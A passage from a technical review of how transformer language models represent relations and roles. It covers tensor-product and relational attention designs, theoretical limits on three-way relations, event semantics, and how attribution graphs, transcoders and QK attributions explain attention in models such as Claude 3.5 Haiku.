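| TP-Transformer, slightly smaller | 43.0 | 80.52 | 52.04 |
| TP-Transformer, much smaller | 30.0 | 79.02 | 54.71 |

In models of nearly equal size, role vectors raised accuracy by about one percentage point within the training range and lowered it by slightly more than one beyond it. The 30-million-parameter version is better evidence for role vectors, because it roughly matched the ordinary transformer with a third fewer parameters. A later paper, *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021), reports a much wider gap on mixed arithmetic, with about 83 per cent for the TP-Transformer and 61 for the ordinary transformer. But the TP-Transformer had trained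 for 1.7 million steps and the ordinary transformer for 700,000.

When Schlag and colleagues sorted one head's role vectors into 20 clusters, digits in numerators and digits in denominators fell into different clusters, even though the model was trained without labels for these roles. When one fraction was divided by another, the assignments for the second fraction were reversed, which is correct because dividing by c/d means multiplying by d/c.

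### Is ordinary attention already a form of binding?

Dhayalkar (2026) argues in *Attention as Binding* that standard attention already does something like role-filler binding. In this view, the key at a position represents a role, the value represents its filler, and a query is a request for whatever fills a given role, so the head outputs a blend of fillers. Dhayalkar compares this with vector symbolic architectures, which bind vectors into a vector of the same size, but reports no experiments.

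According to Dhayalkar, the comparison works best when the keys for different roles are nearly at right angles, attention is concentrated on few positions, and normalisation keeps the vectors' geometry consistent. An example with two nouns shows how much the first two conditions matter. Suppose the agent key is (1, 0) and the query points the same way.

| Length of the query | Patient key | Weight on the agent | Weight on the patient |
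|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0, 1) | 99% | 1% |
| 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | 40% |

In the last row, the head returns almost as much panther as tiger, so a later layer could easily confuse them. Dhayalkar expects trained models to violate the conditions fairly often, because heads serve several functions at once and attention is often spread out. Dhayalkar suggests that these violations explain errors in which a model swaps two variables.

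The reading has trouble with the causal mask, because a key for "agent" has to sit at the agent's own position, and a first noun cannot carry its role there when later words determine it. The query can supply the role instead. At "punched", one head can fetch the preceding noun as an agent or, after "was", a different head can fetch it as a patient. The key then only needs to represent "noun", and the role comes from the choice of head, as in the example with separate coordinates. The TP-Transformer is similar in that its role vector also comes from the receiving position.

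### Attention that returns the relation itself

Another criticism is that a head compares the contents of two positions, which gives it a small piece of relational information, but uses the resulting score only to decide how much content to copy. Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, call the head's output an "entangled mixture" of relations and the features of individual objects. They accept that a transformer can learn relational tasks with enough data, but argue that the mixture slows this learning.

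Their Abstractor replaces the transformed contents that an ordinary head adds up, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, with symbols, Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ sⱼ, where Rᵢⱼ is the relation score, with or without softmax. The symbol sⱼ identifies the source without describing it, for example by its place in the sequence, as *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) also explains in its review of such designs. A head that finds the tiger would return "position 2" but no information about tigers. The pointers in the middle version of the routing claim have the same form, but the Abstractor's are built in.

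The most convincing test was sorting. Altabaa and colleagues generated 48 random objects with a fixed order, showed the model ten of them, and asked for their positions from lowest to highest. The Abstractor needed far fewer examples than a standard transformer. It also beat a control with the same layout but ordinary attention where the Abstractor uses symbols, so the symbols made the difference. Earlier training on a similar sorting task helped the Abstractor but not the transformer. However, sorting requires only the order relation, while interpreting a sentence also requires knowing its words.

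Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, therefore combined ordinary heads with relational ones in the same layer. A relational head in this Dual Attention Transformer chooses where to attend in the usual way and then returns

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (r(xᵢ, xⱼ) W_r + sⱼ W_s)

The vector r(xᵢ, xⱼ) is a list of separately learned comparisons between the two positions, 64 or 128 of them in the language models. It labels the pair independently of why the head attends to it. For example, a head could attend to a word because it is nearby and return a comparison of meanings. The symbol is still necessary, because without it the receiving position would have information about the relation but not about which word it is related to.

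On puzzles about whether shapes match, the dual model needed much less data than a transformer. For language modelling, Altabaa and Lafferty trained on 10 billion tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The dual model's gain there was modest and shrank as the models grew.

| Approximate size | Transformer | Dual Attention Transformer | Reduction |
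|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 16.94 | 16.09 | 5.0% |
| 750 million | 14.65 | 14.31 | 2.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 13.63 | 13.43 | 1.5% |

In the language models, the relations learned in the new channel tended to link words with related meanings, such as "model" with "state", "machine" and "mathematical", rather than words in a syntactic relation. So although the channel was dedicated to relations, the models did not obviously use it for agents and patients. Ordinary heads with distinct OV matrices may already have represented those roles.

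Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, tested the design on grammar. They trained small models on 10 million words for BabyLM, a competition in learning from little text, and tested them on BLiMP, which measures how often a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair. The best dual model scored 70.66 per cent and the best standard transformer 68.16. The gains were largest for structural phenomena such as subject–verb agreement. Among the dual models, accuracy tended to fall as relational heads replaced more of the ordinary ones. The two kinds of model also differed in their activation functions, initialisation and symbols, so attention may not account for the whole gap.

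The same study compared full relational heads with simpler ones that return only symbols, as in the Abstractor, and found no reliable difference on BLiMP at 10 million words. In two matched models trained on 100 million words, the full version scored higher on six of seven benchmarks, with a lead of 3.7 points on entity tracking. That lead could be chance, since three runs of one model elsewhere in the study, differing only in random seed, scored 20.8, 20.8 and 33.6 on the same test. None of these benchmarks tests who did what to whom in reversible sentences, where an explicit label for the token pair ought to help most.

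### Relations with three participants

Labels only partly solve the problem, because each label still belongs to a pair of tokens. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) studies this limit with two tasks on lists of whole numbers. In Match2, the model has to decide for each number whether adding another number from the list can give a multiple of a fixed number M. In Match3, it has to decide whether adding two others can.

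Match2 suits attention very well. Place each number x on a circle at the angle θ = 2πx/M. Two numbers add up to a multiple of M exactly when cos(θᵢ + θⱼ) = 1, and

cos(θᵢ + θⱼ) = cos θᵢ cos θⱼ − sin θᵢ sin θⱼ

The right-hand side is the dot product of a query (cos θᵢ, −sin θᵢ) with a key (cos θⱼ, sin θⱼ). A head with two-number queries and keys can therefore give its highest score to a matching partner, however long the list, as long as it has a default token to attend to when no partner matches.

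For three numbers, the corresponding cosine expands into products with one factor from each of three positions, but a query and a key supply only two factors. Suppose M is 10 and the list contains 3, 8 and 9, which add up to 20, a multiple of 10. The 3 and 8 are part of a match only because 9 is also in the list, but the attention score between them cannot depend on 9. Sanford and colleagues proved that a single attention layer can solve Match3 only if its total capacity (heads times dimensions times numerical precision) grows almost in proportion to the length of the list. They suspect that deeper transformers have no efficient solution either, but their proof does not cover them.

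Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, found a related limit for function composition, such as naming someone's grandmother from a list of people and their mothers. Recording an arbitrary mother for each of n people takes about n log₂ n bits. If a layer's heads together return fewer bits than that, the layer must get some questions wrong. Twelve heads that each return 64 numbers and a normalising term at 16-bit precision return about 12,500 bits, which is too few once the list has about 1,250 people. This limit also applies to a single layer. With two layers, the first can find the mother and the second can look up her mother.

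Sentences are much easier than these puzzles. Sanford and colleagues note that a language model can probably link a subject, verb and object easily, because the words are usually close together and the model can first find a pair and then add the third. They proved that one layer can solve a version of Match3 where all three numbers lie within a fixed window. The embedding size it needs grows with the width of the window and only logarithmically with the length of the list. Another easy version involves finding a number that completes a sum with two adjacent numbers, which an earlier layer could combine into a single item.

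Attention can also score triples of tokens directly. 2-simplicial attention multiplies a query entry by entry with two keys from different positions, then adds up the products to give one score for the triple. This takes much more computation, since 1,000 tokens form a billion ordered triples, compared with a million pairs. In *Fast and Simplex*, Roy and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation by limiting attention to windows of tokens. They report that such models outperformed ordinary ones of similar size on mathematics, coding and reasoning after training on the same number of tokens.

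Another design keeps a vector for every pair of positions and updates it using the vectors of the other pairs that form a triangle with it. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) compared this design with ordinary and three-way attention on Match3. Among shallow models, the one with pair vectors did best, even with matched computing budgets, though all of them did poorly when training data were very scarce. Such a model could store "punched by" as a feature of the pair itself, which an ordinary transformer has no place for.

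Ordinary transformers may nevertheless arrange the participants of a larger relation consistently. Kobrosly (2026), in *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, gave Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters artificial prompts about relations with three to six arguments. For each group of arguments, he calculated the sign of a determinant, which records the group's orientation, much as a sign can distinguish a left-handed from a right-handed arrangement of three arrows. He then measured how mixed the signs were, from 0 bits if all were the same to 1 bit if they split evenly. In all three models, the signs were less mixed for real groups than for scrambled ones. For relations with three arguments, the difference was 0.64 bits in the smallest model and 0.11 in the largest.

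Kobrosly does not claim to have found a circuit. Several layers of pairwise attention could produce a consistent arrangement without any step that handles three tokens at once.

### Turning one event into several pairs

Linguists have their own way of reducing larger relations to pairs. Donald Davidson, in *The Logical Form of Action Sentences* (1967), proposed that a sentence about an action refers to an event. "Jones buttered the toast at midnight" means that there was a buttering of the toast by Jones and that it took place at midnight, which explains why it follows that Jones buttered the toast. Terence Parsons, in *Events in the Semantics of English* (1990), linked each participant to the event separately. In this style, "Ann gave Bob a book" becomes

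giving(e) and agent(e, Ann) and recipient(e, Bob) and theme(e, book)

where the theme is the thing given. One relation with three participants has become three links with two places each.

The event e is needed. Suppose Ann gives Bob a book, Ann gives Carol a pen, and Dan gives Carol a book. If we recorded only pairs of participants, we would find that Ann gave a book, that Ann gave something to Carol, and that Carol received a book. From these three true facts we could wrongly conclude that Ann gave Carol a book. Recording events prevents this mistake, because no single giving involves Ann, Carol and a book.

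A transformer could record each giving as a vector at one position, A₁·Ann + A₂·Bob + A₃·book, written by three heads with distinct OV matrices. A giving then scores one point for each participant that matches the query "Ann as agent, Carol as recipient, book as theme". Each of the three givings above scores 2, and one that fits the whole query would score 3. Attention can therefore check all three participants by comparing a query at one position with a key at another.

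Under a causal mask, "gave" cannot hold the whole record, because "Bob" and "book" come after it. But each link can be stored at the later of the two tokens it connects. "Gave" can attend back to "Ann", and "Bob" and "book" can each attend back to "gave". A later layer could then assemble the record at "book". A code shared by all the words of one clause, similar to an ordering ID, could also take the place of e. Parsons's analysis shows that pairs are enough to express the meaning, but it is a theory of meaning, and a model might organise the same information differently.

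"Ann thinks Bob saw Carol" is a harder case, because one event is part of another.

| Event | Role | Filled by |
|---|---|---|
| thinking | thinker | Ann |
| thinking | content | the seeing |
| seeing | seer | Bob |
| seeing | seen | Carol |

Four pairwise links cover the sentence, but a model has to keep its records of the thinking and the seeing separate. If a late position added them up with one slot for both the thinker and the seer, that slot would contain Ann and Bob, and the sum would be the same for "Bob thinks Ann saw Carol". Schlag and colleagues described this blurring. With separate records, the model can answer "Who does Ann think saw Carol?" by finding the seeing that belongs to Ann's thought and then looking up who did it. These two steps are a function composition, and two events are far below the size at which the limit for a single layer applies. Three-way attention could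 relate Bob, the seeing and Carol in one step, but it would need another step for Ann.

The table also doesn't show whether the event in the embedded clause happened. In "Ann thinks Bob saw Carol", the thinking took place but the seeing may not have, because Ann may be wrong. "Ann knows Bob saw Carol" has the same arrangement of links, but there the seeing did happen. To answer "Did Bob see Carol?", a model therefore has to take account of the verb that governs the clause. It could mark the seeing as "only a thought" at "saw" or "Carol", which would be a feature at one position, or it could leave the record unmarked and attend back to "thinks" when the question comes.

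## What do attribution graphs show, and what do they leave out?

Pairwise attention is enough in principle to keep Ann's thought separate from what Bob saw, but a model could use it in many ways. Patching and knockout test one connection at a time, and the researcher has to know which one to test. An attribution graph covers a whole prompt at once, including the effects of one token position on another. If the routing claim is right, those effects should reveal a good deal about who did what to whom.

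### The replacement model

A feature's effect is hard to trace through an ordinary model because the MLPs are nonlinear. An MLP's response to a "tiger" feature can depend on the other features at that position, so "tiger" has no fixed share in the output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers at the same position. A feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, then writes in proportion to its strength.

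The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of these prompts. An error in one layer changes the input to the next layer, so errors can compound.

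To match the original model more closely, researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. It includes error terms, which add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale vectors before each layer, at the values the original model computed for that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same method, notes that the local model behaves identically to the original only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

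Freezing attention makes the effects between features linear, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment. The only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' thresholds.

### What an edge measures

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. Each feature node belongs to one token position. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

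E(s→t) = aₛ · eₜᵀ J dₛ

Here aₛ is the source's strength, dₛ is the vector it writes, and eₜ is the direction the target reads. The matrix J describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's layer and position affects the stream at the target's, with attention patterns and rescaling factors frozen. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this form for transcoders that write only to their own layer. A cross-layer transcoder needs one such term for each layer the source writes to before the target. All the edges into a feature add up to its total input.

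Two features at the same position can interact directly through the residual stream. Between different positions only attention can carry the effect, so every such edge passes through at least one head. If it passes through exactly one, and that head gives the source position j a weight of Aᵢⱼ when it writes to the target position i, the formula becomes (leaving out the rescaling)

E(s→t) = aₛ · Aᵢⱼ · eₜᵀ W_OV dₛ

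In an invented example, a "tiger" feature of strength 4, an attention weight of 0.6 and a last factor of 0.5 multiply to give an edge of 1.2. If the attention weight were 0.1, the edge would be 0.2. The formula takes the attention weight as given, and the graph doesn't show why it is 0.6 rather than 0.1.

### Pruning and error nodes

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the part of the graph that matters most for the output. They ignore the signs of the edges and express each edge as a share of its target's total input. They then calculate a node's influence on the output by multiplying the shares along each path between them and adding the results. Suppose a "tiger" feature supplies half the input to a "say tiger" feature, which supplies 60 per cent of the input to the output "tiger". If the "tiger" feature also supplies 10 per cent of the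 output's input directly, its influence is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.4.

To prune a graph, researchers by default keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features with similar roles by hand.

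Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the features behind the refusal came from.

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of an attribution graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens. The completeness score gives credit for partly explained paths, by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes doesn't come from error nodes. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for building these graphs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model.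 *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that a new way of training the transcoder raises both scores.

### What a graph can show about a relation

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model an invented name, "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". Three main paths lead to this answer, one from each of the last three words in the name. For example, features at "Digital" have edges to a feature at the final position for outputting a D in the right place, and that feature promotes "DAG".

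The graph represents this simple relation between positions well. It shows which word supplied which letter, and the features at the final position keep the letters in order, much like the slots in the weak version of the routing claim. When the researchers suppressed the features for "Digital" or "Analytics", the features for saying "DA" also weakened, as expected from the graph.

The word "National" had hardly any influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it matters mainly because it affects where heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

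### When attention is the interesting part

The same paper describes prompts for which the graphs were "essentially useless". One of them is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the earlier "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the output. This shows that the model said "Sally" because the word appeared earlier in the text, but not that it chose "Sally" over the other earlier words because "Sally" came after "Aunt". Induction heads were already a well-known explanation for this, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might be seen as a step backwards.

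In the second failure, the graph leaves out more. The model was asked what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered "B". In the graph, this answer comes from the token "B" and from a feature that is active on the tokens after "(b)". The step that requires knowledge, recognising 1945 as the right year, is missing.

On further investigation, the researchers found three features that are active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. The researchers could only guess how these features direct attention to option B. They also considered another explanation, in which the model binds "B" to "1945" with a code like Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs and uses that code to find the letter.

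In both cases, the graph correctly shows which position the answer came from. For a question about who punched whom, that would be useful because it would show whether the model retrieved the right animal or got the answer some other way, though not how it worked out which animal to retrieve.

This gap is harder to notice than an error node because nothing in the graph marks it. Frozen attention counts as part of the explanation in the replacement and completeness scores, so a graph can score close to 1 and still omit the main step. The usual interventions don't reveal the gap either. When Ameisen and colleagues suppress a feature to test a graph, they keep the attention patterns fixed, so the test can't show any effect the feature has on where heads attend.

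### Thousands of routes in one edge

The graphs also don't show which heads carried an edge. In each attention layer, information can stay where it is in the residual stream or move through one of the heads, so a layer with eight heads gives nine options. Four such layers between two features give 9⁴ = 6,561 routes. One of these uses no head and can't connect different positions, which leaves 6,560. The full number is higher because routes through the same heads can stop at different positions along the way.

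Computing the total is easy because J is a product of one matrix per layer, and multiplying the matrices sums all the routes. Separating the routes is hard because their number grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. In GPT-2 Small, a route can pass through any of 12 heads or the residual connection at each layer, so two features ten layers apart have 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion, routes between them. Kamath and colleagues point out that cross-layer transcoders don't solve this problem, and they later filled both gaps with QK attributions, which explain attention scores in terms of features, and head loadings, which divide an edge among heads.

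An edge's weight is a total across attention heads, so it doesn't show what each head contributed. A weight of 1 could be the sum of 5 through one head and −4 through another. An edge from "tiger" to "say tiger" could come from a head that finds agents or from one that copies any recently mentioned animal, and only the first would be evidence that the model had identified the agent.

When an attention head does several unrelated things, knowing that it carries an edge is not enough to determine which of them it is doing. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the pieces of a long word, and one line break with the previous one.

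Other methods also trace what determines attention. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) work backwards from the original model's output, without a transcoder. They can divide the credit for a head's output among the earlier components that contributed to its queries, its keys and the content it copied. In GPT-2 Small, their method recovered three known connections between heads, including which of these inputs each connection used. But the method traces whole heads and MLPs, so a path shows which components contributed, not which features they passed on.

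### Graphs for the tiger and the panther

Suppose a left-to-right model reads one of the three sentences below, followed by "The one who threw the punch was the". The table lists the edges we would expect if the model answers correctly by retrieving the agent's name from the earlier sentence. We inferred these edges from how the graphs work and did not run an experiment.

| First sentence | From "tiger" to the output "tiger" | From "panther" to the output "panther" |
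|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther. | strong | weak |
| The panther punched the tiger. | weak | strong |
| The tiger was punched by the panther. | weak | strong |

In the first two sentences, the strong edge starts at the first noun. A graph for either one would show that the answer came from that noun, but not whether the model identified the roles or just favours first nouns. The passive sentence can distinguish these, because its strong edge should start at the second noun if the model identified the roles.

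Comparing the first and third sentences also shows what the graph would leave out. The features at "tiger" are identical in both because of the causal mask, and the output "tiger" reads the same direction, so only J can differ in the edge formula. J consists of the OV matrices, which are the same in both sentences, and the frozen attention weights and rescaling factors. Rescaling alone is unlikely to move the answer from one noun to the other, so the difference must come mainly from the attention weights, which the graph doesn't explain.

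This applies to direct edges, but the model could also combine information in an intermediate feature. For example, heads might copy to the full stop both "tiger" and the fact that the verb is passive, activating a "tiger as patient" feature there. The graph would then include that feature and its edges from "tiger" and "was", and would show much of how the model computed the tiger's role.

The influence of "was" and "by" could therefore help distinguish the versions of the routing claim. The passive sentence differs from the active one only in these two words, so they must be what changes the answer. If they have strong paths to the answer in the graph, the model probably combined them with the nouns in features, as the weak version allows. If they have almost no influence, like "National" in the acronym, they probably affected the answer through the attention patterns. Pruning might then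 remove them from the graph, even though the answer depends on them.

### How faithful are the graphs?

An attribution graph may also be wrong about what it includes. The local replacement model gives the same output as the original model on its prompt, but it could get there by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing features in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

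An attribution graph can show different steps from the ones the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a small model of a logical function, where the model's workings were known. The transcoder could turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps that gave the same output. If the model computes B from A and then C from B, the graph may show A producing both B and C directly.

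The paper attributes this partly to widely used sparsity penalties. The penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues, for example, depends on the length of all a feature's output vectors joined together. If a feature of strength 1 writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, the joined length is 1. Writing another such vector to a later layer raises this to √2, or about 1.41, while using a second feature for that vector would raise the total to 2. The penalty also levels off for strongly active features, so the extra output adds even less to it.

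Ameisen and colleagues saw this shortening mainly as an advantage. On one analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. But they noticed that the shortening hid a chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other.

For relations between words, the damage should be limited in one respect, because a transcoder feature writes only at its own token position and so cannot replace the attention step that brings "tiger" to a later position. A transcoder could still skip a feature such as "tiger as agent" after that step, which would make a model that represents roles look like one that only retrieves names. The paper reports preliminary evidence from real language models that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes lead to sharply different accounts of the same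 behaviour.

Separate transcoders also have problems. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found that many of their features closely match a single neuron of the original MLP. In one comparison of two training runs, with about 32,000 features each, roughly 94 per cent of these neuron features had a close match in the other run, compared with about 9 per cent of the remaining features.

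The other features also failed to match the MLP's Jacobian, which describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. The edges in attribution graphs are meant to capture such responses. A transcoder can reconstruct an MLP's output well and still mispredict how that output would change if one input changed.

For all but one of the transcoders tested, neuron features made up at least 40 per cent of the graph nodes in the last third of the layers. They were much less common in early layers, and in two models they became widespread only about halfway through. In the Llama model that Prakash and colleagues studied, the codes linking characters to drinks took effect before the halfway point. If other models are similar, the graphs may be least reliable in the layers where a model links participants to one another.

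## Can features explain where a head attends?

In the passive sentence about the tiger and the panther, "was" and "by" can change the answer by changing where heads attend. A graph with frozen attention patterns omits that step. Kamath and colleagues designed QK attributions and head loadings to account for it.

### Multiplying out the score

A QK attribution breaks down a head's score for a pair of positions, xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, which is linear in each of the two vectors. Kamath and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so they can write both vectors as sums of features. Suppose feature m has direction vₘ and strength aₘ at the receiving position, and feature n has direction vₙ and strength cₙ at the source. Multiplying out the two sums gives

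sᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ cₙ (vₘᵀ W_QK vₙ) + terms that involve a bias or an error

The bias is a constant vector in the autoencoder's reconstruction, and the error is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. With these terms included, the sum equals the head's score exactly. If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs, so Kamath and colleagues rank them by size and examine the largest.

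In an invented example, a model has read "The tiger was punched by the panther. The one who threw the punch was the", and a head at the last position computes its attention score for "panther". Two features are active at both the last position and "panther".

| Query feature (strength) | Key feature (strength) | vₘᵀ W_QK vₙ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| looking for the one who acted (2) | noun after "by" (2) | 0.9 | 3.6 |
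| a noun comes next (3) | animal (1) | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| a noun comes next (3) | noun after "by" (2) | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| looking for the one who acted (2) | animal (1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The score is 4.4, and most of it comes from the first pair. In "The tiger punched the panther", the feature for a noun after "by" would be inactive, so the score would be only 1.4. A list like this would show how "by" affects the answer through attention.

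### Dividing an edge among heads

A researcher also needs to know which heads to examine. In a transcoder graph, an edge can sum over billions of routes through different heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using features at every layer. Each edge then connects neighbouring layers, so each route along it passes through at most one head, and longer paths must pass through features in between. Several heads in the same layer can still contribute to one edge. In GPT-2 Small, up to 12 heads could contribute to an edge between two positions.

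The loading of head h on the edge from source feature s to target feature t is

aₛ aₜ · (vₜᵀ W_OVʰ vₛ) · Aʰ

where Aʰ is the weight the head gives to the source's position when it writes to the target's. Suppose the source has strength 4 and the target 2. A head with a middle factor of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.6 then has a loading of 2.4. If a second head has a middle factor of −0.1 and a weight of 0.5, its loading is −0.4, and the two together give an edge of 2.0.

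A drawback of using autoencoders on the residual stream is that researchers have to use gradients to estimate the effect of one feature on another through an MLP, and the estimate may hold only for the prompt in question. With transcoders, this effect is linear. As alternatives, Kamath and colleagues tried replacing the attention layers with a kind of transcoder that reads from several tokens and, separately, adding autoencoders on the attention layers' outputs. In both cases, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

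### Why the model says "Sally"

The earlier graph for "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku copied "Sally" from the first sentence, but not why it copied that word. The new measurements show two attention steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend back to "Aunt" because features for first names on the query side interact with features for titles on the key side. These heads add the information that "Sally" is the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. This is the standard account of induction heads, expressed in terms of features.

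Kamath and colleagues then weakened the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of heads with high loadings, so the content available for copying did not change. When they removed the feature, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

They had to change roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the heads to get this result. They tentatively attribute this to what they call the "hydra head" effect, in which later heads seem to compensate when one head stops attending to a position. In support of this, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of all the others. A loading describes how much a head contributed in one run, so a head with a high loading might still seem unimportant when a researcher blocks it and later heads compensate.

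A head can check more than one thing at a time. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Features for "Mary" at the last position interact with a feature at "Sue" for the token after "Mary". Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle at the two positions interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt or uncle, contribute little. The score is therefore the sum of two independent checks, and a token that passes both gets a higher score than a token that passes one. A head could find a word that is both an agent and part of the punching event in the same way.

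These features do not fully explain where the heads attend. If a text mentions several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the most recent title, which depends on position. Kamath and colleagues left this question for later work. The problem is greater in models with rotary position embeddings, where the matrix between two positions changes with the distance between them. The factor of 0.9 in the invented example might apply at a distance of 8 tokens and fall to 0.5 at 20, even with the same features active on both sides. A researcher can use the right matrix for each distance, but no feature in the list will represent the distance.

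### Choosing the right option

The other failed graph was for a question about the year the Second World War ended, which the model answered with option B, 1945. Kamath and colleagues found a fairly small group of heads that carry the edges from B to the answer. These heads tend to attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature whatever the query, because the query-side bias interacts with that feature. They do so more strongly when features at the last position indicate that the model has to answer a multiple-choice question.

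To test this, the researchers weakened the feature on the tokens of option B and added it to those of A or C. They report that these experiments confirmed the mechanism. The knowledge that 1945 is the right year therefore enters through the attention pattern, which is why it was missing from the original graph.

Researchers could not fully explain how the model recognises the correct answer. The "correct answer" features seem to draw on a feature at the option itself for 1945 as the end of the war, and on features for the end of the war in the question. But error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. Reconstruction error can therefore leave the explanation incomplete even after researchers have explained the final attention step.

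### Yellow bananas and red bananas

The example most directly relevant to the routing claim comes from Kamath and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They had expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it does this.

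In the graph, the answer "Yes" depended on "correct answer" features, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. The answer "No" depended on features for false statements about equalities, which received input from a feature for discordant statements. Each of these features was active in only one of the two prompts.

Both the plausible-property feature and the discordant-statement feature received strong input from "banana". The inputs included some features for bananas and many for nouns in general. They varied somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite conclusions. Because "banana" comes before the colour, the causal mask makes the vector at "banana" identical in both prompts, so no description of that vector could explain the difference.

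The head loadings showed that one set of heads carried the edges in the yellow prompt and another set carried them in the red one. Kamath and colleagues call these concordance heads and discordance heads. Both kinds can attend from the colour back to "banana", and the QK attributions show when each does so.

| Interaction between features | Effect on concordance heads' score | Effect on discordance heads' score |
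|---|---|---|
| yellow (query) with banana (key) | raises it | lowers it |
| red (query) with banana (key) | lowers it | raises it |

If the colour fits, the concordance heads attend to "banana", and their OV circuits convert its vector into a feature for a plausible property. If it doesn't, the discordance heads attend to "banana" and produce the feature for a discordant statement. The same source vector can therefore lead to opposite answers, depending on which heads attend to it.

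The researchers tested this on the yellow prompt by changing only the query-side input to these heads. They strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended more. Even moderate changes to the features switched the answer from "Yes" to "No". In further experiments, scaling the output of a single head of either kind also changed the answer, and scaling several heads together had a stronger effect.

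Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, and that the model accepts the statement only if all the checks succeed. One clear mismatch may be enough to reject it, just as a person can tell without multiplying that 24 × 4 is not 1023331, in their comparison, because the number is far too large.

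The same heads also seem to check sums. The model answered "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" when 6 replaced 5. At "23", the query has features for numbers separated by an interval of 5. Their interaction with "5" raises the concordance heads' score and lowers the discordance heads' score, and their interaction with "6" does the opposite. The model seems to use the gap between 18 and 23 to check the second number. Again, the researchers found no clear evidence that it first computes the sum and then compares it with 23.

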